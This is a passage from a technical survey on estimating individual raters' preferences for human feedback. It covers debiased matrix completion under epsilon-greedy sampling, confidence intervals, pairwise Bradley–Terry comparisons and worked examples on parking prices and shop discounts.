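Estimating the reward of a response requires ratings from people who don't seem to like it, as well as from people who do. Epsilon-greedy selection collects few ratings from the first group, and each receives a large weight. In one simulated run by Duan and colleagues, the algorithm chose arm 1 in phase two 18,761 times in cells where it was the better arm and 1,281 times, or 6 per cent of the total, in cells where it was the worse one. If the propensities had stayed constant at those frequencies and both kinds of cell had equal influence, those 1,281 observations would have produced about 94 per cent of the variance.

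The imbalance grows as exploration fades. With $\varepsilon_t=ct^{-\gamma}$, the inverse propensity of the apparently worse response is $2t^\gamma/c$, which increases without limit unless $\gamma=0$.

### Theorem 3 and nearly equal responses

Theorem 3 covers any weighted sum of cells, known as a linear form. A table of weights $Q$ specifies the question, and the quantity of interest is

$$m_a(Q)=\sum_{i,j}Q_{ij}M_a(i,j).$$

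A $Q$ with a single 1 picks out one rater and one prompt. Let $w_a(i,j)$ now be the influence of each cell on the projected estimate $\widehat m_a(Q)$. Duan and colleagues prove that, as the table and the number of requests grow,

$$\frac{\widehat m_a(Q)-m_a(Q)}{\nu_aS_a\sqrt{d_1d_2/T^{1-\gamma}}}\to N(0,1).$$

For response 1,

$$S_1^2=T^{-\gamma}\sum_{\text{1 is better}}w_1(i,j)^2+\frac{2}{c(1+\gamma)}\sum_{\text{0 is better}}w_1(i,j)^2.$$

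The first sum covers ratings from exploitation and the second covers those from exploration. The factor $2/(c(1+\gamma))$ comes from averaging the inverse propensity $2t^\gamma/c$ over time. The formula for response 0 swaps the two sets of cells.

The theorem assumes everything that Theorem 1 does and requires three further quantities to approach zero:

$$\frac{r^2d_1\log^5d_1}{T^{1-\gamma}},\qquad \frac{\nu_a}{s_{\min}}\sqrt{\frac{rd_1^2\log d_1}{T^{1-\gamma}}}\,\frac{\sum_{i,j}|Q_{ij}|}{S_a},\qquad \frac{\nu_a}{s_{\min}}\sqrt{\frac{rd_1^2d_2\log d_1}{T^{1-\gamma}}}.$$

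The last one compares the noise with the weakest factor. The middle one makes the theorem's conditions harder to satisfy when $Q$ spreads its weight over much of the table.

There is also an arm-optimality assumption, which limits near-ties. Take the cells where the two expected ratings differ by less than a small gap $\delta$, with

$$\delta^2=C(\nu_0^2+\nu_1^2)\frac{rd_1\log^4d_1}{T^{1-\gamma}}.$$

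The total squared influence of the nearly tied cells must be negligible compared with that of the cells where response 1 is clearly better, and also with that of the cells where response 0 is clearly better. In a near-tie, small errors decide which response looks better. The propensity can then switch between high and low throughout data collection, and the variance doesn't settle at a predictable value. Zhang and colleagues' simulation with two equally good options showed the same instability.

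Duan and colleagues describe the assumption as weaker than the usual ones in bandit research, because it allows the gap to shrink as the table grows. For human feedback, it could still be seriously restrictive. If no rater prefers either of the two responses to a particular prompt, every cell in that column is a tie. The column holds about half of the squared influence on any single rater's estimate for that prompt, so the assumption fails. Showing each response with probability 1/2 would avoid the instability, since the propensities would no longer depend on which one looked better.

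To compute an interval, the platform replaces the unknown quantities with estimates. The noise variance, for example, is estimated by

$$\widehat\nu_a^2=\frac1n\sum_{t=T_0+1}^{T}\frac{\mathbf 1\{a_t=a\}}{\pi_t(a)}\left(Y_t-\widehat M_{a,t-1}(i_t,j_t)\right)^2.$$

Theorem 4 shows that the normal limit survives this substitution. The main errors for the two responses are uncorrelated because each request produces a rating of only one of them, so their variances add. A 95 per cent interval for the preference $m_1(Q)-m_0(Q)$ is therefore the estimated difference plus or minus

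$$1.96\sqrt{\left(\widehat\nu_0^2\widehat S_0^2+\widehat\nu_1^2\widehat S_1^2\right)\frac{d_1d_2}{T^{1-\gamma}}}.$$

As ratings accumulate, the width shrinks at about the same rate as the error bound in Theorem 1.

### One rater or the average rater

Estimates for individuals and for the whole group differ greatly in precision, even when they use the same data. The next table applies the variance formula to a hypothetical platform with 1,000 raters, 1,000 prompts, rank 5 and a noise standard deviation of 1 point. Each prompt has a brief and a detailed response, and the platform shows each with probability 1/2. The entries are approximate half-widths of 95 per cent intervals for the difference in expected rating, in points on a scale from 1 to 5. They include only random error and assume the theorem's conditions hold.

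| Whose preference for detailed responses? | Weights in $Q$ | 49 ratings per rater | 640 ratings per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater, one prompt | 1 in one cell | 1.77 | 0.49 |
| Average rater, one prompt | 1/1,000 throughout one column | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| One rater, average prompt | 1/1,000 throughout one row | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Average rater, average prompt | 1/1,000,000 in every cell | 0.02 | 0.005 |

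With 49 ratings per rater, the average in PRISM, a confidence interval for one rater and one prompt would span 3.5 points of a scale 4 points long. Detecting a half-point preference would take about 640 ratings per person, far more than any public dataset described so far provides. Epsilon-greedy selection with propensities of 0.9 and 0.1 would widen every interval by about two-thirds if each response looked better in half of the relevant cells.

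Estimating one rater's average over many prompts is much more realistic, provided that the arms mean the same thing for every prompt. It also makes the low-rank assumption less important. Without projection, the interval for a single cell would be ten times as wide, at ±17.7 points for 49 ratings per rater. But the intervals for the three averages would be about as wide as those in the table, so a platform could use the unprojected estimate for them and avoid the risk that projection removes a minority's preferences.

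Other choices of $Q$ compare people directly. For a given prompt, putting 1 in one rater's cell and $-1$ in another's tests whether the two differ in how much they like a response. $Q$ can also represent a plan for assigning prompts to raters. *Statistical Inference for Matching Decisions via Matrix Completion under Dependent Missingness* (Duan, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses it this way for crowdsourcing platforms that match workers with tasks. In the simplest version, every worker receives one task per round and no task goes to two workers, so the observed cells in a round are not independent. Duan, Ma and colleagues prove that the intervals are still valid and about as precise as if the cells were independent. An annotation contract with weekly quotas would create similar dependence. However, their theory assumes that past assignments were random and not influenced by earlier answers.

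### Simulated intervals

To test the intervals, Duan and colleagues filled a 300 by 300 table for one arm with random numbers between $-100$ and $100$ and kept its two largest factors. For the other arm, they added random numbers between $-2$ and $2$ to the table and again kept the two largest factors. The noise had a standard deviation of 1. They did 1,000 runs with $\gamma=1/3$ and 1,000 with $\gamma=1/4$, each with 60,000 requests.

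Histograms of the standardised errors closely matched the normal curve for one cell in each table, the difference between the two tables in that cell, and the difference between two cells of one table. The match remained good with 30,000 requests, with ranks of 5 and 10, with less exploration in the constant phase, and with different noise levels for the two arms.

Duan and colleagues also tested ranks that were too high, using 5 instead of 3, 7 instead of 5, and 10 instead of 8. The errors stayed close to normally distributed. These tests did not include ranks that were too low, which are the greater danger with raters and would centre the intervals in the wrong place.

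Asking some raters the same question twice would help detect such errors. If two ratings of a cell have independent noise, the expected product of their residuals equals the squared error of the estimate. *Active multiple matrix completion with adaptive confidence sets* (2026) uses repeated observations to bound the average squared error over the whole table. The bound assumes uniform sampling but doesn't require knowing the rank or the noise level, and its margin shrinks with the inverse square root of the number of repeated cells. Human raters who remember an earlier answer may repeat it, so their noise might not be independent, and the calculation would then overstate the error. The bound also can't show which raters the table represents badly.

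Intervals can be slightly too narrow even when a histogram looks normal. Han and colleagues measured coverage, the share of intervals that contained the true value, in 5,000 runs with 50 by 50 tables of rank 3. For nominal 95 per cent intervals on a single entry, coverage was about 91 per cent after 1,000 steps and 93 to 94 per cent after 3,000. At rank 7, it was still only about 91 per cent after 3,000 steps. Their measurement matrices had independent normal entries, so each observation, unlike a rating, carried information about every cell.

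The signal in Duan and colleagues' simulation was also far stronger than any that human ratings could provide. The two singular values were about 1,981.3 and 1,950.5, which makes the typical entry

$$\sqrt{\frac{1981.3^2+1950.5^2}{300\times300}}\approx9.3,$$

or about nine times the noise. On a scale from 1 to 5, no expected rating is more than 2 points from the midpoint. Even if every rating were at one end of the scale, the noise would have to be about 0.2 points to give the same ratio. Raters would have to be almost perfectly consistent, so the simulations give little reason to trust intervals for weak preferences.

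Even well-calibrated intervals might be too wide to be useful. According to the variance formula, after 200 requests per row, the simulation's interval for the difference between two arms in a typical cell extends about 0.96 points either way. That margin is small compared with entries of 9, but on a five-point scale it would be larger than most differences between two competent replies.

### Parking prices in San Francisco

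The city's SFpark project aimed to keep 60 to 80 per cent of the spaces on each block occupied. Duan and colleagues took hourly records for 34 downtown blocks from April 2011 to March 2012. Their 22 columns were the 11 hours from 7 am to 6 pm on weekdays and the same 11 hours on weekends. A price of $3.50 or more counted as high. The reward was zero if occupancy fell within the target range, and otherwise the negative of its distance from the range, so an occupancy of 90 per cent scored $-0.1$. They chose rank 5 from a scree plot.

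The data had 105,825 observations across 748 cells, or about 141 per cell. A sparse preference table has far fewer, so the study provides little evidence about recovering rows from a few ratings each.

Because the algorithm couldn't set prices in the past, Duan and colleagues stepped through the records, let the algorithm choose a price each time, and kept only the observations where the city had charged that price. They compared the resulting tests with those from an offline method that used all the data.

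On weekends at the 400 block of Battery Street, where occupancy was consistently below 60 per cent, both methods favoured the low price at every hour. Their results differed sharply for weekday afternoons at the 200 block of 2nd Street. The table gives p-values for the claim that the high price was better there, so values near 0 favour the high price and values near 1 favour the low price.

| Hour starting | Matrix completion bandit | Offline method |
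|---|---|---|
| 12 noon | below 0.001 | 0.999 |
| 1 pm | below 0.001 | 0.999 |
| 2 pm | below 0.001 | 0.999 |
| 3 pm | 0.783 | 0.265 |
| 4 pm | below 0.001 | 0.035 |
| 5 pm | 0.983 | below 0.001 |

In four of the six hours, the methods give opposite results, each with high confidence. Duan and colleagues trust the bandit's results more, because afternoon occupancy fell from over 80 per cent to nearly 60 per cent while the city kept prices high. That drop somewhat supports the bandit's results from noon to 2 pm, although other things may have changed during the year. If the same argument applies to 5 pm, it counts against the bandit's result for that hour.

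The p-values are probably too small because the theory treats the noise in each observation as independent. The city adjusted prices only four times in the period, so many observations of a cell come from successive days at the same price, and roadworks or a new shop could affect all those days together.

In a separate comparison, the bandit reached the target occupancy in more blocks and hours than the city's policy in almost every period, and it also did better than an earlier machine-learning method. But when the algorithm chose a price the city hadn't charged that day, Duan and colleagues had to estimate what occupancy would have been, using the nearest date on which the city did charge that price.

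### Discounts in an online shop

The second dataset is much closer to a preference table. It has 790 customers, 1,196 products and 6,393 orders, which fill at most 0.7 per cent of the customer-product cells. The two arms were offering a discount and offering no discount, and the reward was the profit margin multiplied by the quantity sold.

Duan and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for one customer who had ordered seven products. For two of the products, withholding the discount was significantly better under both the bandit and the offline method. There was no significant difference for the other five under either method. The bandit's intervals were slightly wider, as expected with inverse propensity weights.

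The intervals have little theoretical support at this sample size. Even with rank 1, constant exploration and an unknown constant set to 1, Theorem 1 would require about 60,000 observations. The study had about a tenth of that before discarding the orders in which the shop's decision didn't match the algorithm's. The records also include only completed orders, so they can't show whether a discount persuaded a customer to buy at all. Duan and colleagues removed products whose large discounts had led to losses, which could make discounts look better than they were.

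Agreement between the two methods doesn't resolve these problems, because both used records from the same shop with the same gaps.

### Replaying records without random choices

Replay evaluates an algorithm using only the recorded events that match its choices. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* that replay can reproduce a live test without bias if the events are independent and the original system chose every action uniformly at random. With two actions, each event then has a probability of 1/2 of matching the algorithm's choice, regardless of context, so the retained events are representative. Replay results on Yahoo's front page agreed well with live tests.

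San Francisco raised the price for a block and hour if average occupancy had been above 80 per cent, lowered it if occupancy had been below 60 per cent, and otherwise left it unchanged. Suppose price has no effect on a certain block, which is 90 per cent full in busy months and 70 per cent full in quiet ones. If this rule leads to high prices mainly in busy months and low prices mainly in quiet ones, the average reward will be near $-0.1$ for the high price and near 0 for the low price. Replay would make the low price look better, and more data of the same kind would make that conclusion look more certain.

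Inverse propensity weighting doesn't help here, because the weights account for the algorithm's probability of choosing a price but not the city's probability of charging it. An observation is kept only if the algorithm chose the price the city charged. Given the past occupancy, the city's rule charged one price with probability 1 and the other with probability 0, so no finite weight can make up for the missing observations. The shop's records give no probabilities for its discounts, so neither dataset can show whether the intervals contain the true effects as often as they should.

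The random choice does not have to be uniform. Li and colleagues note that any randomised rule will do if one discards further events at random to even out the probabilities, though this uses less of the data. *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (2014) also describes extensions to records from a different but known rule, which have higher variance. A human-feedback platform could test the method on its own records if it had drawn responses at random, given every response a chance of appearing, and stored the probabilities.

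## From ratings to pairwise comparisons

The debiased estimates described so far need numerical ratings. Most preference data record only which of two outputs a rater chose, and the probability of that choice is a nonlinear function of the difference between the outputs' scores. A platform can estimate a separate table of win probabilities for every pair of outputs, which keeps the residual correction exact but spreads the answers over many tables. Alternatively, it can keep one table of scores and divide each residual by the slope of that function. This makes better use of the answers but leaves a bias that depends on how accurate the current estimate is.

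### What a choice reveals

Suppose that a prompt has $m$ outputs, and let $s_i(a)$ be rater $i$'s score for output $a$. If the Bradley–Terry model holds for each rater separately, rater $i$ prefers $a$ to $b$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(s_i(a)-s_i(b)\big).$$

Comparisons depend only on differences between scores, so they identify each rater's scores up to an additive constant. This constant can differ from prompt to prompt because raters compare outputs for the same prompt. The usual convention, called centring, is to choose the constant so that each rater's scores for a prompt's outputs sum to zero.

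Centring never raises the rank of a table and can lower it. The table for responses A, B and C, with original scores of 1 to 3, has rank 3 before centring and rank 2 after. Centring also removes differences in leniency between raters, so the platform doesn't have to estimate them.

However, comparisons cannot answer some questions that ratings can, such as whether one rater likes response A more than another rater does. Comparisons can show whether one rater prefers A over B more strongly than another does, but only relative to how consistently each rater answers. An estimated gap of 2 instead of 1 between A and B may mean that the rater has a stronger preference or answers more consistently. For a linear form to be estimable from comparisons, its weights in $Q$ must sum to zero over the outputs for each rater and prompt.

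A choice also carries less information than the feelings behind it. Chen, Fuh and Tsai (2026), in *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings*, use the standard account of where the logistic curve comes from: a person's momentary liking for an item is its score plus a random shock, and the person picks the item with the higher total. For the usual choice of shock, the difference between two shocks follows a logistic distribution. Fisher information measures how much one observation reveals about an unknown number, and its inverse is the variance per observation that the best large-sample estimate attains. If a platform could see the momentary difference itself, each observation would carry information of 1/3 about the gap $g$ between the scores. The choice alone carries

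$$\sigma'(g)=\sigma(g)\big(1-\sigma(g)\big),$$

which is also the slope of the logistic curve. It equals 0.25 for evenly matched outputs, 0.105 at a gap of 2 and 0.018 at a gap of 4. Recording only the choice therefore keeps 75 per cent of the information in an even match, but only 31 per cent at a gap of 2.

### A table for every pair

The simplest adaptation treats each pair of outputs $(a,b)$ as an arm. The answer $Y$ is 1 if the rater picks $a$ and 0 if they pick $b$, so its expected value is the win probability $P_{ab}(i,j)$ for rater $i$ and prompt $j$. The platform keeps one table $P_{ab}$ for each pair. The residual correction for ratings stays exact because its proof uses only the expected value of the answer.

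For one rater and one pair, an interval for the win probability can be converted into an interval for the score gap by transforming its endpoints. A 95 per cent interval from 0.6 to 0.8 for the win probability becomes an interval from 0.41 to 1.39 for the score gap, with the same coverage, because the logistic function is strictly increasing.

With a separate table for each pair, the number of tables grows quickly. Two outputs per prompt need one table, four need six, and ten need 45. A vote between A and B adds no data to the table that compares B with C. Theorem 1's bound on the squared error grows in proportion to the number of arms, so with equal noise the bound for 45 pair tables would be 4.5 times the bound for ten rating tables. Estimates from separate tables can also contradict one another, implying that the same rater prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A few people may really have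 such preferences, but with sparse votes noise is the more likely cause.

The bandit's selection rule also needs to change. It normally picks the arm with the highest expected reward. If the reward were the win probability, the rule would keep showing the most lopsided pair. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) uses a more suitable loss, called strong regret. For each question, it adds up how far each of the two displayed answers falls short of the best answer available for that user. Theorem 3's variance formula divides the cells according to which of two arms has the higher reward, so a rule based on strong regret would need a new formula.

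Finally, the logistic curve can raise the rank. Near zero,

$$\sigma(x)=\frac12+\frac{x}{4}-\frac{x^3}{48}+\dots$$

If the table of gaps has rank $r$, the constant adds at most 1 to the rank, the linear term adds $r$, and the cubed entries add up to $r(r+1)(r+2)/6$. For $r=3$ the total is already as high as 14, and later terms can add more. The extra factors hardly matter while gaps are small, because the straight line $1/2+x/4$ stays within 0.02 of the true probability for gaps up to 1. At a gap of 3 the line gives 1.25, which is not a valid probability. Fan, Kwon and Zhu (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences*, explain why a modest number of factors can still be enough. If people's scores vary smoothly with a few hidden features of the items, so do the win probabilities, and a few standard functions approximate them closely. A pair table with few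 factors is therefore most plausible where tastes are mild, since strong preferences require more factors.

### One table of scores

The alternative keeps a single score table and adapts Duan and colleagues' debiased estimator to choices. The construction below has no published guarantee.

Take one prompt with $m$ outputs and $d_1$ raters. Let $\hat s_i(a)$ be the platform's centred estimate just before step $t$. When rater $i$ compares $a$ with $b$, the estimated gap is $\hat g=\hat s_i(a)-\hat s_i(b)$. Define the rescaled residual

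$$R_t=\frac{Y_t-\sigma(\hat g)}{\sigma'(\hat g)}.$$

The numerator is a difference in probability, and dividing by the slope converts it into a difference in score. Write $e_a=s_i(a)-\hat s_i(a)$ for the error in one score. If the estimate is close to the truth, then

$$E[R_t\mid H_{t-1},i,a,b]=\frac{\sigma(g)-\sigma(\hat g)}{\sigma'(\hat g)}\approx g-\hat g=e_a-e_b.$$

Let $p_t(i,ab)$ be the propensity of asking rater $i$ to compare $a$ and $b$ at step $t$. The corrected table adds $R_t/(m\,p_t)$ to the rater's score for $a$, subtracts the same amount from the score for $b$, and leaves everything else alone. Averaging over all the pairs that include $a$ gives an expected correction of about

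$$\sum_{b\ne a}p_t(i,ab)\,\frac{e_a-e_b}{m\,p_t(i,ab)}=\frac1m\sum_{b\ne a}(e_a-e_b)=\frac{(m-1)e_a+e_a}{m}=e_a.$$

The propensities cancel, and the errors for the other outputs add up to $-e_a$ because both tables are centred. If every rater and every pair is equally likely, $p_t=2/(d_1m(m-1))$, and the multiplier becomes

$$\frac{1}{m\,p_t}=\frac{d_1(m-1)}{2}.$$

With 1,000 raters and four outputs, the multiplier is 1,500. If there are also $d_2$ equally likely prompts, each with its own $m$ outputs, the multiplier is $d_2$ times as large.

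Adaptive selection changes only $p_t$. Suppose raters arrive uniformly and the platform picks among three pairs with probabilities of 0.87, 0.07 and 0.07, as in the earlier example. An answer about a rarely asked pair then counts 5 times as much as under uniform selection, and an answer about the favoured pair counts 0.38 times as much. As with ratings, the method then averages the corrected tables over all steps after an initial phase and takes the closest table of rank $r$. This approximation keeps every row centred.

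The running estimate can come from the same kind of online update as before. If $u_i$ is the rater's vector and $v_a$ and $v_b$ are the outputs' vectors, the update for the logistic model is

$$u_i\leftarrow u_i+\frac{\eta_t}{\pi_t}\big(Y_t-\sigma(\hat g)\big)(v_a-v_b),\qquad v_a\leftarrow v_a+\frac{\eta_t}{\pi_t}\big(Y_t-\sigma(\hat g)\big)u_i,$$

and $v_b$ moves by the same amount as $v_a$ in the opposite direction. Here $\pi_t$ is the probability of the pair once the rater has arrived. Suppose that there is one factor, the rater's value is 1 and the outputs' values are 0.5 and $-0.5$, so that the model gives the better output a 73 per cent chance. If the rater picks the other one and $\eta_t/\pi_t=0.1$, the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.79 and the predicted chance falls to 69 per cent.

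Sharing one table lets comparisons with a third output help estimate the gap between two outputs. If all outputs are evenly matched and all pairs are equally likely to be compared, the variance of an estimated gap before projection is $m/2$ times smaller than it would be from direct comparisons alone, or five times smaller with ten outputs. This gain depends on each rater's choices following the Bradley–Terry model. If a rater has cyclic preferences, the indirect comparisons would distort the estimate.

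### The error that weighting cannot remove

The approximation in the derivation biases the corrected gap. With a guess of 0, the slope is 1/4 and the corrected gap averages $4(\sigma(g)-\tfrac12)$. This average is 0.92 for a true gap of 1 and only 1.52 for a true gap of 2, and it never exceeds 2, however large the true gap is.

The next table shows the average result for a true gap of 2, starting from different guesses.

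| Guess | Average after correction |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.52 |
| 1 | 1.76 |
| 1.5 | 1.92 |
| 3 | 1.41 |
| 4 | −1.73 |

Guesses of 0 and 4 are equally far from the truth, but the overconfident guess of 4 does much more harm. The slope there is only 0.018, so the formula magnifies the residual 57-fold, and the resulting estimate reverses the rater's preference. A platform could guard against this by capping its estimated gaps.

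Good guesses make the bias small very quickly, because for small errors it is roughly

$$\tfrac12\big(1-2\sigma(\hat g)\big)(g-\hat g)^2.$$

Reducing the error in the guess to a tenth reduces the bias to about a hundredth. For example, correcting a guess of 1.9 gives 1.996. The correction for choices is biased without a good guess, whereas for ratings a better guess only made the correction more precise. Leaving the early steps out of the average therefore matters even more for choices.

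Win probabilities can be estimated without bias, but no formula can give an exactly unbiased estimate of the score gap from a fixed number of answers to one query. The expected value of any such estimate is a polynomial in the win probability. The score gap is the log-odds of that probability, which goes to infinity as the probability approaches 1, while a polynomial stays finite.

Noise also grows as the slope falls. Once a rater has arrived, the variance of a single direct correction is about $1/(\pi_t\,\sigma'(g))$ when the guess is good. This is 4.4 for an even match with a propensity of 0.9, and 566 for a pair with a gap of 4 and a propensity of 0.1. Platforms that concentrate on close matches, as Chatbot Arena did, rarely ask about lopsided pairs, so these pairs have both a large gap and a low propensity.

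Intervals are wide even under favourable conditions. Suppose that most matches on the earlier hypothetical platform, with 1,000 raters and 1,000 prompts, are nearly even. If the variance formula for ratings carries over, 49 comparisons per rater again give a 95 per cent interval of ±1.77 for one rater and one prompt, but the interval is now for the gap between two scores. For an indifferent rater, it covers win probabilities from 15 to 85 per cent. With 640 comparisons per rater, it would cover 38 to 62 per cent.

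### Individual users as rows

Fan and colleagues come closest to proving the guarantees needed for individual raters' scores in the score table. Their own table has a row for each user and a column for each pair of items. They first fit the win probabilities by least squares, with a penalty on the singular values. They then convert each probability into a score gap with the inverse of the logistic curve, and average the gaps to get scores. To undo the shrinkage from the penalty, they take one Newton–Raphson step, which adds the residual divided by both the known sampling probability and the logistic slope. They compute the initial estimate from one half of the data and the residuals from the other, swap the halves and repeat, and then reduce the rank with a projection.

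They prove that the resulting estimate of the gap between two items for one user is approximately normal, and they use this to build intervals for that user's whole ranking. They assume that each user compares each pair independently with a fixed probability, so earlier answers can't influence later queries.

They also show that using other users' comparisons can greatly reduce the number each user must make. If there are about as many users as pairs, the number needed per user depends on the complexity of the preferences but, apart from logarithmic factors, not on the number of items. Learning one user's scores from that user's comparisons alone takes a number at least proportional to the number of items. But 1,000 outputs make 499,500 pairs, and with only 1,000 raters, the theorem's conditions would require each rater to judge a large share of those pairs.

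For a numerical test, Fan and colleagues used data on 780 users and 40 videos from the Chinese app Kuaishou. They converted the fraction of each video that a user watched into a score from 0 to 13, centred the scores and simulated choices from them. Each user compared about 390 of the 780 possible pairs of videos, far more than raters compare in most public datasets. On that scale, a five-point difference gives the higher-scored video a 99.3 per cent chance of being chosen, so the simulated users were much more consistent than people choosing between two competent replies.

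For larger groups, Fan and colleagues average the individual gaps, which can produce a different winner from a count of votes. If three raters prefer A to B by 1 and a fourth prefers B by 4, the average gap favours B by 0.25, but A would win 55 per cent of their comparisons.

### Task categories as rows

Two papers by Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun study tables that compare language models across kinds of task. *LLM Evaluation as Tensor Completion* (2026) allows the table to have further dimensions, such as language or user group. Results for a user group are still averages over people, though the mathematics would also apply to individual raters if each supplied enough comparisons.

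The main concern is how to weight comparisons that carry different amounts of information. The most precise estimator gives close matches more weight. Computing those weights requires inverting the information matrix restricted to changes that preserve low rank, which can magnify errors in individual entries by a factor that grows, in the worst case, with the square root of the table's larger dimension.

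The tensor-completion paper addresses this by dividing each residual by its Fisher information, which for the Bradley–Terry model is the logistic slope. This step, called score whitening, makes every comparison count equally, and an inverse probability weight then corrects for unequal sampling. This method is the closest published form of the score-table correction. The paper's worked example for evenly matched models leads to the same multiplier as above, once we restore a factor for the number of task categories that is missing from its last line.

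Whitening weights comparisons equally, which makes the estimate less precise. Suppose two comparisons measure the same unknown, one in an even match and one at a gap of 3. Weighting them by information gives a variance of 3.4, while whitening gives 6.5. The difference disappears when all matches are close.

The proofs require independent draws from a fixed distribution and a split of the data in which some folds supply the estimate and another supplies the residuals. When queries are chosen adaptively, a random fold is not independent of the rest, because the platform chose that fold's queries based on answers in the other folds. Basing each estimate only on earlier answers, as in the rating version, avoids this problem but needs a different proof.

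Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun (2026), in *Low Rank for Rank*, study which rankings the data can support. They fit a penalised low-rank table of scores, then re-estimate each model's and each task's vector with small logistic regressions. They prove that the largest error in the table is of order $\sqrt{\bar d/n}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $\bar d$ is the larger dimension and $n$ is the number of comparisons. The result assumes a fixed rank, bounded scores, factors spread over many rows and columns, and nearly uniform sampling. They then use a one-step correction to get joint confidence intervals for many score gaps, and convert these into a range of possible ranks for each model.

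The method was tested with rank 3 on 81,150 Arena comparisons of 30 models in ten task categories. The table gives the average share of each task's top five models that each method got wrong, using random subsets of the data.

| Share of data | Comparisons | Low-rank table | Separate Bradley–Terry fit for each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,623 | 57.7% | 65.4% |
| 10% | 8,115 | 36.4% | 42.7% |
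| 20% | 16,230 | 29.4% | 33.3% |
| 50% | 40,575 | 22.1% | 19.8% |

Sharing information helps when data are scarce and stops helping once each task has thousands of votes. The comparison is somewhat biased against the low-rank method because the "correct" top five came from separate Bradley–Terry fits to the full data, including the subset being tested.

The simulations in *Low Rank for Rank* used 50 tasks, 50 models, rank 5 and 16,000 comparisons, or about 320 per task. In a test of two gaps on one task, the joint 95 per cent region contained the true values in 95.0 per cent of 500 runs. But the interval for a model's rank was 36.7 places wide on average, out of 50, and the method correctly settled whether a model belonged in the top ten only 29 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for separate fits. If the tasks were raters, these results suggest that 320 answers from each would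 leave most of their rankings unresolved.

### Comparisons through other outputs

Low-rank structure shares information between rows, while a comparison graph shares it within a row, because votes between A and B and between B and C together help estimate how A compares with C. In *Fisher Random Walk*, Zhang, Belloni and colleagues (2025) work out how much weight to give each vote when the scores are functions of the prompt that a neural network may estimate.

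Their solution is analogous to an electrical network in which each output is a junction and each compared pair is a wire whose conductance is the total Fisher information in its votes. A current sent from A to C divides among the available paths, and the current through each wire gives the weight for that pair's residuals. The variance of the estimated gap is the resistance between A and C.

The same method applies to the earlier example of 1,000 votes among three equally good responses. The 100 direct votes between A and C have a conductance of $100/4=25$. The 450 votes between A and B and the 450 between B and C each have a conductance of 112.5, which gives 56.25 in series. The total is 81.25, so the standard error of the estimated difference between A and C is $1/\sqrt{81.25}$, or 0.11, and the direct votes receive 31 per cent of the weight in the estimate.

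Zhang and colleagues prove that these weights give the most precise estimate possible in large samples. The proof requires that the graph of compared pairs not depend on the answers. The model also has no term for the rater. One could add recorded traits such as age or language to the description of the prompt, but raters with the same traits would still have the same scores.

### Adaptive queries

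In *GL-LowPopArt*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) let the platform change its queries once. In the first stage, their method fits a penalised low-rank table. In the second, it adds rescaled residuals from new answers, limits the influence of extreme values, and discards small singular values. The curve biases the second stage, but they prove that this bias is at most proportional to the squared error of the first estimate. The first stage must therefore be accurate, but the number of answers it needs grows only with the square root of the number in the second stage, so its share of all answers shrinks as more are collected. This requirement disappears if the curve is replaced by a straight line.

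The best second-stage design depends on the goal. To learn every entry of a table of yes-or-no answers equally well, *GL-LowPopArt* would query each cell in proportion to the inverse of its slope, so it would ask most often where the answer is nearly certain and least often where the match is close. Its theorem bounds the total error but doesn't provide confidence intervals. It also requires queries that cover every direction in the table, so a platform would first have to remove the unidentifiable shifts, for example by measuring each rater's scores relative to one output.

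Fully adaptive methods exist as well, but they pursue different aims. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, choose pairs online under a low-rank model that permits cycles. It sets the probability that one output beats another at $\sigma(\phi^\top\Theta\phi')$, where $\phi$ and $\phi'$ are the outputs' known features and swapping the outputs reverses the sign. If A, B and C sit at equal angles on a circle and

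$$\Theta=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.8\\-0.8&0\end{pmatrix},$$

then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. The model can thus reproduce the majority cycle that defeats Bradley–Terry, but it describes the population as a whole and still doesn't reveal that each rater has a clear favourite.

Puech and colleagues' system adapts to individuals. It chooses among six teaching styles for simulated students who each ask 24 questions, and it learns from earlier students what preferences to expect. It removed 44 to 48 per cent of the avoidable regret that random pairs would cause. Their model uses known features of each style and question instead of a low-rank table. They measured regret, but not how accurately the system estimated each student's preferences.

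In a study of an online wine shop, Chen and colleagues model individual consumers' preferences using low-rank factors, logistic comparisons and inverse probability weights. They have to estimate the weights because the shop's records don't show which wines each customer considered. They assume that a pair's chance of entering the data is the product of two separate chances, one for each wine. They also treat every category a customer bought as preferred to every category the customer didn't buy. A platform that draws pairs with recorded probabilities needs neither assumption.

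| Work on comparisons | Whose preferences | Low rank | How queries arise | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | individual users | yes | random, fixed probabilities | intervals |
| Tensor-completion paper | averages by task or group | yes | independent draws | intervals |
| *Low Rank for Rank* | averages by task | yes | independent, nearly uniform | intervals for gaps and ranks |
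| *Fisher Random Walk* | averages by prompt | no | random, fixed probabilities | intervals |
| *GL-LowPopArt* | one unknown table | yes | one change allowed | error bounds |
| Lee, Hong and colleagues | whole population | yes | adaptive | regret bounds |
| Puech and colleagues | individual users | no | adaptive | measured regret |
| Chen and colleagues | individual consumers | yes | exposure, estimated | recommendations |

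Sargent and colleagues' confidence intervals allow pairs to be chosen adaptively, but only for a single ranking shared by all raters. No published method seems to combine adaptive comparisons, a low-rank table of individual raters' preferences and confidence intervals, though one may exist, since new work in this area appears often.

A proof for the score table would have to show that the logistic updates make every entry accurate even when earlier answers determine which pairs are compared. The squared error of the entries would have to shrink faster than the width of the intervals, or the bias from the logistic curve would eventually dominate. The propensities and slopes would also have to stabilize enough to make the variance predictable. Until someone proves this, a platform can at least simulate raters with known scores, select pairs with its own rule, and count how often the intervals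 contain the true values.

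## What exploration costs and how to need less of it

Inverse propensity weighting works only if the platform sometimes shows responses that look worse. The usual measure of the cost is regret, the total expected reward lost by not showing the best response every time. For ratings,

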